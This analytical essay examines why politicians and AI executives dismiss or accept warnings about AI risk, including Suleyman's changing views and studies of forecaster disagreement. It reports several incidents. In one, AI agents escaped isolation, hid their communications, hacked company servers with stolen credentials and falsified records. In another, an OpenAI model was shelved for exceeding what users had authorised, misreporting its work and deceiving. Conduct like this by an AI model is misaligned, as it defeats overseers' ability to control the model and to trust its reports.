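In February 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told an international AI summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He argued that heavy regulation could kill a promising industry, and that large companies sometimes ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. He added that this did not mean abandoning all safety concerns. He also said that AI would make workers more productive and would never replace human beings.

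His remark about jobs rejects a forecast, and by saying "never" he rules it out regardless of the evidence. His points about regulation don't reject one, because they could be correct even if AI is very dangerous.

Two months later a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*. In this scenario AI speeds up its own development until companies have built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In one of its two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone. Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the United States should pause if AI seemed to be slipping out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He was still hopeful about jobs, and pointed out that cash machines had not put bank tellers out of work.

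Vance chose to read an alarming document, so it is hard to say that he looked away. His comparison with bank tellers is a real argument, though a weak one, because a cash machine does one part of a teller's job and the forecast is about machines that could do most of it. His objection to a pause also depends on its own grim forecast of what would happen if China got ahead.

David Sacks, whom President Donald Trump put in charge of AI and cryptocurrency policy, wrote on X in August 2025 that the "doomer" narratives had been wrong. He said they had predicted that one leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind, but several companies' models were performing about equally well and kept overtaking one another. He also thought predictions of mass job losses were overblown, because AI still needed people to give it instructions and check its work.

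Sacks argued as a sceptic should, by naming a prediction and comparing it with events, but he announced the result too early. Kokotajlo's group had predicted a rapid take-off in 2027, so a close race in the summer of 2025 couldn't refute it. A close race also gives little reassurance about misuse, or about a loss of control that several companies could each cause.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has objected mainly to the effect of warnings about AI. At a Paris technology conference in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had said about AI and jobs. He added that developers who want AI to be safe should build it in the open. On the podcast No Priors in January 2026, he complained that respected people had done damage with end-of-the-world stories, which he said could scare off investment that would make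 AI safer.

If Huang is right that investment makes AI safer, too much gloom could be harmful, but the gloomy forecasts could still be true. On jobs, he was less dismissive than his attack on Amodei suggests. He told CNN in July 2025 that AI would affect everyone's job, that some people would lose theirs, and that losses would outweigh gains if the world ran out of new ideas to work on.

Trump made the bluntest dismissal on 14 September 2026, when he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Calling the fears a hoax accuses the people giving the warning of deliberate deception and does not address whether they are right. Of the four cases, this one looks most like the refusal Suleyman describes.

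Trump returned to the subject on 4 October, when he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

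Trump's position may have moved less than these remarks suggest. By "bad elements" he could mean fraud or cyberattacks and still think the danger to humanity is invented. A task force under an intelligence chief could be meant to reduce a danger, win a race or do both. The condition he attached to guardrails concerned China, not what AI systems can do. Still, he went from "hoax" to accepting guardrails in about two months. A fixed reflex would not have changed so quickly, although politics could have changed his language as fast as evidence.

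### Warnings from the people building AI

In May 2023, a few months before *The Coming Wave* appeared, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the heads of the three leading AI laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates also signed.

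The signatories were the kind of people Suleyman had in his boardroom, and the statement they signed described a worse possibility than anything on his slides. Not all technology leaders, then, refuse to contemplate catastrophe. But the statement gave no probability and committed no one to act. Suleyman also complained about people who agree with the criticism and then carry on as before, and that complaint could apply to every chief executive who signed.

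Gates has continued to warn about AI. In August 2026 he said that it could eliminate jobs permanently and disrupt human relationships, and he urged governments to prepare (IBTimes UK, *Bill Gates Warned of the Next Pandemic*, 2026). Amodei, who had predicted that AI would wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, was still warning about such jobs in late November (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, 2026).

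By September 2026, leaders of AI companies also publicly supported slower development. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety with one another. Altman said work on safety need not wait for an exemption. On 18 September, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported.

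Executives who thought the danger imaginary would have little reason to request an exemption, unless the alarm is a form of marketing, as some critics claim. But the request requires little sacrifice, because a chief executive can sincerely support a slowdown that everyone joins and keep building at full speed until everyone does. A company that delayed a profitable system while its rivals pressed on would be better evidence of conviction.

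### Changes of mind

Bengio, a Canadian researcher who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in October 2023 that it was very hard on a researcher's ego to accept that decades of work might be dangerous to humanity. Like Suleyman, he admitted that he had not wanted to think about it much, and he suspected that the same was true of others.

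Bengio's account is the best support for Suleyman's diagnosis from anyone other than Suleyman, because Bengio was describing his own motives and had nothing obvious to gain by it. But the feeling he described was closer to wounded pride than to dread of a catastrophe, which fits Dan Kahan's idea that people resist information that threatens their standing.

New evidence changed Bengio's mind. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but when he tried ChatGPT after OpenAI released it in November 2022, he was surprised at how capable it was. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that human-level AI could arrive within two decades, and possibly within a few years. His earlier calm may have been partly reasonable, since a danger a century away needs less attention than one that could come in ten years. People who have changed their minds may also judge their old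 views too harshly, and mistake an ordinary error about timing for avoidance.

Bengio's account also leaves out people who faced the same question and remained calm, since they had no change of mind to write about. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was nonsense. He argued that language models have no lasting memory, do not understand the physical world and cannot really reason or plan. He may have been avoiding an unpleasant thought, as Bengio says of himself, but he also gave specific technical reasons for his view.

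Some people reversed their views more recently, after events had overtaken the reasons they had given. Dwarkesh Patel, an American podcaster who interviews AI researchers, wrote in June 2025 that human-level AI was not imminent, chiefly because AI models could not learn on the job as a new employee does. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

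The forecasting group Sentinel, which monitors large-scale risks, moved its predicted date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

These forecasts are about speed. Someone could expect superintelligence in 2028 and look forward to it, so a shorter timeline is bad news only for people who also think the technology is dangerous. But it does remove the comfort of believing that superintelligence is far away, and both Patel and Sentinel gave up that comfort in public. Neither runs an AI company or a government. Admitting a mistake may even help a forecaster's reputation, but it would usually hurt a minister or chief executive.

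In May 2026 Altman revised a forecast in the more comfortable direction, telling an audience at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and that his "intuitions were just off". Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, reported the remark as part of a wider retreat from predicting job losses by AI leaders, including Amodei. Amodei's November warning suggests that any retreat was partial.

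Altman gave a good reason for revising his view, which was that fewer people had lost their jobs than he had expected. But because this was good news, his revision alone can't rule out an optimistic update bias, the tendency to revise beliefs more in response to good news than to bad.

### Suleyman on superintelligence

Suleyman has himself dismissed a grim forecast. In his 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, he said the "obsession with superintelligence" had distracted people from the real debate. His reason was partly tactical. Policymakers who heard about machines taking over decided the subject was speculative and not for them, whereas national security officials listened soberly when he talked about misuse.

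He also disagreed with the forecast, saying he did not expect a model to escape containment, deceive people and persuade them to give it more resources. He thought AI pursuing its own agenda would not be a problem for the next few years, but might become a legitimate concern in eight, ten or twelve years, and that people should plan for it.

This counts as pessimism aversion under the definition in his glossary, but probably not under his stricter one. He gave reasons and a rough date and showed no sign of fear, although the executives in his boardroom also gave reasons.

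Suleyman's book called for buying time and slowing down, and the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pressed him on how this fit with his own company's plans. Inflection AI was planning a training run 10 to 100 times larger than the one that had produced GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Suleyman replied that a run of that size was not dangerous in itself, and that the greater threat came from powerful tools spreading to large numbers of people. He added that others would build such models whether or not he did, and that taking part gave him influence, for example at the White House, where Inflection and six other companies had just signed voluntary safety commitments. He said he would step back from AI that improves itself or acts autonomously when that became necessary.

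A reader who commented on the interview called this a weak answer. The reader argued that a chief executive who really wanted to reduce the risk of extinction would at least try to get the four or five leading companies to slow down together before declaring it hopeless. In September 2026, three years later, Suleyman called for the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety.

In November 2025 Suleyman announced a Microsoft team to develop what he called humanist superintelligence, meaning very advanced AI that always serves people. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing its own research into artificial general intelligence and had limited the size of the models it could train, until a new contract removed those limits. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports his response when asked about Sacks,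 who wanted faster development and less regulation. Suleyman said that Sacks was "totally right" about accelerating. He added that developers should go as fast as they could within the limits needed to prevent harm, and that he rejected "binaries of boom and doom".

Suleyman's warnings became sharper over the following weeks. In December 2025 he promised to stop work on any system with "the potential to run away from us", according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). Later that month he told BBC radio that fear was "healthy and necessary" and that anyone who wasn't a little afraid was not paying attention, as The National (2025) reported. His book, by contrast, blames fear for making people look away. In the same broadcast he warned that AI could become uncontrollable within the next few years without proper regulation, according to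 The Independent's *Microsoft’s Mustafa Suleyman warns against ‘uncontrollable’ AI*.

He had therefore moved his date for the danger from the early or middle 2030s to the next few years. In June 2026, he said in Decoder's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job* that superintelligence was just around the corner. He argued that AI performance had risen steadily with every tenfold increase in computing power, and that developers had increased the computing power behind their models a trillionfold in 15 years.

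That reason is based on evidence, but the growth in computing power can't have surprised him, because in the 2023 interview he had predicted models a thousand times larger within three years. He may have been surprised by how much the larger models could do. He also began to describe superintelligence as close after Microsoft had become free to build it and had put him in charge of the work. Readers can't tell from his public statements how much the evidence influenced him and how much the job did.

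In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman said he would step back from self-improving AI when necessary. In June 2026, he told Decoder that faster, compounding progress would require models that can invent new knowledge and improve themselves, for instance by choosing which hypotheses to pursue and generating their own training data. If Microsoft gets close to building such models, outsiders will be able to see whether he steps back as he promised.

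### From jobs to tasks

Suleyman's forecasts about work have changed mainly in emphasis. Fortune (2024) reported that in January 2024 he feared AI would eventually displace workers, with serious economic consequences if governments did not regulate it, though the full effects were probably years away.

In February 2026 he gave the Financial Times a much shorter timescale. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks. He listed lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, and said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated" within 12 to 18 months. The headline of *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) extended the forecast to all white-collar work.

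When Decoder's interviewer read the quotation back to him in June, Suleyman objected that he had said "tasks", not "jobs". He expected the automation of routine work to give people more time for creative work and judgement. Mousicos described this as backtracking.

He is right about what he said in February, but the distinction is less reassuring than he implied. Suppose a law firm has 100 lawyers and AI takes over 60% of each lawyer's work. Forty lawyers could then handle everything the firm did before. All 100 would keep their jobs only if clients wanted two and a half times as much legal work, which might happen if it became much cheaper.

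Suleyman had made this argument himself in the boardroom, and his answer to Decoder was close to the executives' reply that AI would make workers more productive. He still warned about the longer term, telling the interviewer that AI would go on to automate more tasks, jobs and roles, whether that took a few years or twenty.

The interviewer suspected that politics had softened the industry's message. Graduation audiences had booed speakers who praised AI, some places had banned data centres, and chief executives who had talked about replacing jobs were now talking about health care. Suleyman replied that his views had not changed in six months, and he pointed to the warnings in his book and his more than a decade of work on health. Both accounts fit his public statements, since he could have kept the same beliefs but changed which ones he stressed. Unlike Altman, he did not say that events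 had proved him wrong, and they could not yet have done so, because the period he gave in February ends between February and August 2027.

### The "silicon species"

In a TED talk in April 2024, Suleyman suggested thinking of AI as "something like a new digital species". He meant it as a friendly image, and predicted that people would come to see AI systems as companions. In September 2026 he used almost the same image as a warning, telling the BBC that AI without proper controls could evolve into a "silicon species" that competes with humans (Hunt, 2026, *Mustafa Suleyman warns AI could become 1 silicon species*).

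Suleyman (2026) makes the fuller argument in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, an essay published on 16 September. He writes of a "synthetic species" and criticises how Anthropic trains its AI model, Claude. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, in which the company says it is unsure whether Claude's interests matter morally. Suleyman holds that AI is not conscious. He argues that a system trained to think it might be conscious would act as though it had rights, and that controlling such a system "may well be impossible".

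To show what AI can already do, Suleyman describes an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, each supposedly sealed off from the others, were trying to get the highest score on a test. They built a hidden message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke out onto the internet and hacked into the servers of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. They also falsified records to hide what they had done.

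In 2023, he called worrying about risks such as escape and deception a distraction. He now cites a real case of both, which shows him responding to evidence. But the incident took place in 2026, after he had begun warning that AI could become uncontrollable, so it can't be what first changed his mind.

The incident also gives little support to his main argument. By his own account, the agents were chasing a test score, and he asks readers to imagine how much worse things would have been if the agents had also believed that they had rights. The incident is evidence that AI can evade control without that belief. To find out whether the belief makes matters worse, researchers would need to compare models that differ only in what they are taught in training about their own consciousness.

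Suleyman's argument may be right, but this warning is easier for him to give than the one he delivered in the boardroom, because it is mainly about a competitor's methods, with his own approach, in which AI stays subordinate to people, as the remedy. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic, but *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had said in June that Microsoft wanted to "eliminate" what it pays for Anthropic's models.

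Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, welcomed the debate but objected to alarmist language from parts of the AI industry, which she thought could scare the public without informing it, according to The News International's *Microsoft warns AI could become a rival ‘silicon species’* (2026). In his 2023 interview, Suleyman had described people's fear of pessimistic outlooks as a recurring obstacle. Yet three months before Hall spoke, he made much the same complaint as hers, telling Decoder that talk of a "singularity" or a "job apocalypse" was unhelpful and scared people because it presented something vague and threatening as inevitable.

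## Other explanations for dismissal and inaction

An executive may call a grim forecast far-fetched, or accept it and carry on as before, for reasons other than pessimism aversion. A company that acted on the forecast when its competitors did not might lose business to them. The executive may also object to the proposed remedy, not have heard the worst of the news, or have studied the evidence and found it weak. Each of these explanations leads to at least one prediction that the others do not.

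| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Incentives and rivalry | Leaders who expect a catastrophe keep building, but support rules that also bind their rivals |
| Dislike of the remedy | The same person finds the same forecast more believable when it comes with a remedy they like |
| Blocked bad news | Staff see more danger than executives do, and executives change course once they see what the staff have seen |
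| Reasoned disagreement | Sceptics can say what would change their minds, and do change them when it happens |

If Suleyman's emotional explanation is right, people will take a warning more seriously once they are calmer, even if the facts, incentives and proposed remedy stay the same. More than one explanation can apply to the same person.

### Incentives and rivalry

*The Coming Wave* offers a rival explanation for inaction alongside pessimism aversion. In a chapter called "Unstoppable Incentives", Suleyman and Bhaskar explain why developers will keep going, starting with national rivalry. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player of the board game Go, in Wuzhen, China. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The other incentives in the chapter are profit, open research, the need for new technology to deal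 with problems such as climate change, and the ego of scientists who want to be first.

A simple game shows how rivalry can keep companies racing even when they see the danger clearly. Two companies each decide whether to race or pause. Each would lose 100 units in a catastrophe, and the chance of one is 10% if both race, 8% if only one does and 2% if neither does. A company that races gains 7. If both race, each gains 7 and expects to lose 10 (10% of 100), which leaves −3. If only one races, it expects −1 and the other expects −8. If both pause, each expects −2. Each company therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both paused.

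| | B races | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | A −3, B −3 | A −1, B −8 |
| **A pauses** | A −8, B −1 | A −2, B −2 |

If company B races, company A gets −3 by racing and −8 by pausing. If B pauses, A gets −1 by racing and −2 by pausing. A therefore races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with −3, although each would have had −2 if both had paused. Both companies know exactly how dangerous the race is, so denial doesn't explain why they fail to stop.

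Now suppose both companies wrongly think each of these chances is half as large. They still race, so an outsider watching only their behaviour would notice no difference. But they now expect to gain 2 from a race and lose 1 from a joint pause, so they would oppose a treaty that made both stop, while companies with accurate beliefs would welcome it. If AI company leaders would also accept an enforceable slowdown, their public support for slower development in September 2026 therefore fits rivalry better than denial.

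The result depends on the numbers. If each company stood to lose more than 350 in a catastrophe, each would do better to pause even while the other raced, because the extra two percentage points of risk would add more to its expected loss than the 7 it earned by racing. An executive who expected to die in the catastrophe might well put the loss that high. Rivalry explains such a person's behaviour only if they think pausing would barely reduce the risk, because somebody else would build the system anyway. Suleyman gave that reason in 2023 when an interviewer asked about his company's plans. The game also leaves out the harm to everyone else, so a race that suits two companies could still be terrible for the public.

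"Unstoppable" is a stronger word than any such argument can support. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical critique of long-range predictions about technology, points out that Suleyman sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself and sometimes attributes it to outside causes. If those causes are incentives, governments can change them.

### Dislike of the remedy

People sometimes reject a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay named this solution aversion. Their 2014 paper *Solution Aversion* reported four studies, three of them on climate change.

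In one experiment, American participants read an expert forecast of how much temperatures would rise this century. The forecast came with a policy response, which was either government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, or a plan that relied on the free market and new green technology. Among Republicans, 55% accepted the forecast when it came with the free-market policy and only 22% when it came with regulation. The policy made no difference to Democrats.

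The fourth study reversed the politics by asking about violent break-ins. *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (Bangor Daily News, 2014) reports that liberals were much more worried about intruders after reading that gun control would reduce the violence than after reading that it would increase it.

Campbell explained the effect by saying that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem", according to Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014). He also said that a proposed solution should not logically affect belief in the problem. That is true of the solution itself, but proposing it can reveal something about the messenger. A Republican who sees a forecast next to a carbon tax may take the writer for a political opponent and trust the forecast less. Some participants may also have used the temperature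 question to express their opinion of the tax.

Many proposed remedies for AI risk are easy to dislike, including licences for developers, a halt to development and, on Suleyman's own account, perhaps mass surveillance. Solution aversion could therefore explain why someone who hates regulation finds the danger implausible. It explains Suleyman's two scenes less well. He does not mention proposing any particular measure to the executives in the boardroom, though they may have guessed that he wanted one, and the people in the seminar proposed controls of their own.

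Researchers could test whether technologists doubt warnings about AI partly because they dislike the proposed remedies. They could give all participants the same forecast of an AI-designed pandemic, then tell half that the solution is to license AI companies and half that it is to spend public money on vaccines and air filters. If technologists in the second group believed the forecast more, their doubts would have at least as much to do with the remedy as with the catastrophe.

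### Bad news that does not reach the top

Executives may also be calm because their staff have not told them everything, or because middle managers have softened the warnings. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers said about 1 in 100, and managers said about 1 in 100,000. The commission also found that engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had advised against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them, and the officials who made the final decision never heard about the objection.

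OpenAI's decision in late September 2026 to cancel the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra bears on whether AI companies have the same problem. The company's researchers had raised concerns during testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model did not do well enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what work it had done. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor.

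Less than two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no further details.

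Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three researchers wrote in their letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

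The cancelled release is the clearer evidence, because nobody disputes the main facts. Researchers found something bad, and people with the power to stop the launch heard about it and stopped it. But stopping it also made commercial sense, since customers would not want a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. The delay was also short. By 19 November OpenAI had released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz (2026) listed among that week's news in *AI #195*.

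Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the dismissals without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. Even on the researchers' account, the dispute was about information leaving the company, whereas the test results only had to reach the company's own leaders. A company could listen carefully to bad news from its staff and still restrict what outsiders learn. The three researchers also feared that the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If so, OpenAI's executives may hear less bad news in future, whatever the reasons for the dismissals, and outsiders will then be able to infer less about the danger from the executives' calm.

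### Disagreeing for reasons

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. It is the best-known sceptical argument of recent years, and it compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually, through people's decisions about how to use them.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up published later that year, describes the steps between a new ability in the laboratory and its effect on society. A company has to build a product around the ability, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each step takes time. Nearly a year after OpenAI first released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on a typical day. In a survey of American doctors,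 12% said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep AI under control without first working out how to give it the right goals. They still expect profound effects on work, and they note that chatbots have already done harm that hardly anyone predicted, such as drawing some users into delusions.

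Their position is hard to test against most news about what AI can do. They predict slow effects rather than slow progress, so they say a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone doubt it. But they also make predictions that researchers can check, for instance that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself.

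That condition is now closer to being met. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is already speeding up AI development, and that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic adds that AI cannot yet design and develop its successor entirely by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that laws, institutions and the pace of human habits limit AI's power from outside, so they would still constrain an AI that improved its own design.

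In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) partly accepted the argument that AI is a normal technology. He agreed that its effects on jobs had so far been slow, since unemployment in the United States was below 5% and employment was rising even in some occupations that had looked vulnerable. But he was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and thought governments might have to stop companies from selling dangerous systems.

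He identifies a real gap, because criminals do not have to wait for organisations to adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded this in May 2026 in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay, and agreed that AI poses a risk of misuse. They still opposed restrictions on what companies may release, and argued that society should invest in resilience, meaning many separate defences that limit the harm an attacker can do. So solution aversion does not affect everyone who dislikes a remedy, since some still acknowledge the problem.

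Other sceptics were still engaging with the forecasts in November 2026. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, writes that it would be nice but wrong to dismiss the people who expect superintelligence soon as charlatans. He separates their view of where AI is heading from their claims about speed and scale. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, has come to doubt that AI's ability to improve itself is the right subject for the safety debate. By contrast, *AI is Not Normal Technology* attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly to people's wish that it were true. That wish may explain the essay's popularity, but it does not rebut the essay's argument that technology spreads slowly.

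*Why They Disagree* (2025) collects a larger set of sceptical arguments, breaking the debate about existential risk into 143 lines of reasoning. It records 21 optimistic arguments about how quickly AI could become powerful enough to be decisive. Ten of these, each from a different speaker, rest on the claim that present progress offers no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Others hold that developers will add safety controls gradually, or that physical limits will slow any attempt by AI to improve itself. These are claims about the world, and some look weaker now than when the speakers made them.

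### Two months of argument

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). Participants exchanged arguments over several months and earned rewards for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. At the end, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

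The Forecasting Research Institute then tried to find out why such people disagree. In spring 2023 it recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. They read, debated online and talked on video calls for eight weeks. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups' median estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 hardly converged.

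| Group | Before | After | Median hours spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 80 |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% | 31 |

These sceptics engaged with the subject, spending more than twice as long on it as the worried experts did, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics also expected AI to become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, compared with 88% for the median worried expert.

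The two groups disagreed mainly about speed. The median worried expert expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics put the chance of very severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the worried experts' 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also lists this among the most thought-provoking points in its interview with the economist Ezra Karger, who worked on the study. People who could not bear pessimistic conclusions would be unlikely to give such harm a 30% chance, though doing so may be easier when most of the danger lies centuries away.

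The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long theoretical arguments, while the worried experts started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. Either starting point could be a reasoned judgement, a habit of mind or both. The institute raises the possibility that something other than evidence influenced their views. One of the best predictors of whether someone in either group would change their mind was whether their peers did.

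The study had 22 participants, too few to tell us much about technologists in general, and none of them had to decide whether to release a product. It shows that intelligent people can study a warning for weeks, understand it and still reject it. Even so, the sceptics' own estimate of a 0.12% chance of catastrophe would justify some precautions. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, that chance would amount to nearly ten million deaths on average. Many of the sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high.

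The sceptics also said that they gave little weight to theory but that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views, for example if METR or a similar group found that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. OpenAI's agents partly met this standard in July 2026 when they escaped and used stolen credentials, but they were trying to finish a task, not avoid a shutdown. Asking the same 11 sceptics for new estimates would be a good test of whether they meant what they said.

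### Sceptics who were wrong, and alarms that were false

AI has advanced faster than several confident forecasts predicted. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

That same month, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argued that language models were no longer improving exponentially, as they had in 2022 and 2023. It found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician, and concluded there was plenty of time to make superintelligence safe. Sixteen months later, Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reported that AI was speeding up research and that experts thought superintelligence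 might arrive as soon as the following year.

The Brookings article supported its view by citing diminishing returns from larger models and a survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce general intelligence. It also accepted that developers would eventually have to face the existential risk. A forecast can be wrong without being biased, but unbiased forecasters should sometimes expect too much progress and sometimes too little. Both groups in the tournament expected too little on the Olympiad, including the experts who were more worried. That looks more like a general expectation that things will change slowly than a refusal to face danger.

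Sceptics can also point to many failed alarms. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed far fewer. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor listed the manipulation of elections by AI among the dangers that many people had thought imminent but that had not materialised, though they could judge only the elections held up to then.

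Some alarms look false only because people acted on them. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong when the year arrived. But countries that had done much less also had few serious failures, so the repairs can't be the whole explanation.

A poor record of past alarms should lower confidence in the next one, but only by a limited amount. If only one alarm in fifty about a new technology proved right, a listener who knew nothing else would give the next one a 2% chance, which is more than 16 times the sceptics' final estimate for AI. The sceptics could fairly reply that none of the correct alarms was about human extinction, which is a reason to go lower, though not to zero. Someone who cites Ehrlich's mistake but ignores the Olympiad is choosing evidence to suit a conclusion.

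### What might work

If leaders reject warnings out of fear, it should help to tell them what they can do. In *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation Upon Attitudes and Behavior* (1965), the psychologists Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones warned Yale students about tetanus and urged them to get vaccinated. About 3% of the students who received only this general advice went for the vaccination, compared with 28% of those who also received a campus map with the health centre marked and suggestions for fitting in a visit. The students already knew the campus, so the map gave them little new information.

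*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 groups of people and found that frightening messages moderately changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The messages worked better when they described the recommended action as effective. In Kube's climate study, however, the films did not significantly change viewers' behaviour even when they included advice on what to do. Most of the research also concerns health, where a person can solve the problem with a single appointment. A chief executive can't do that for AI, although Suleyman could have asked his boardroom for something specific, such as money for safety testing.

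If bad news does not reach a company's leaders, managers need to make it easier to deliver. The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a premortem in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Before a project starts, the team imagines that it has failed badly, and everyone writes down why. Giving these reasons doesn't seem disloyal, because the leader asked for them. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, 2010), students assessed a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic, and a premortem reduced their confidence in it more than listing its strengths and weaknesses did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if confidence was too high, as it is among overconfident executives, and the experiment did not test whether premortems prevent failures. Premortems still seem more promising than teaching people about their bias,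 which did not work in the climate study.

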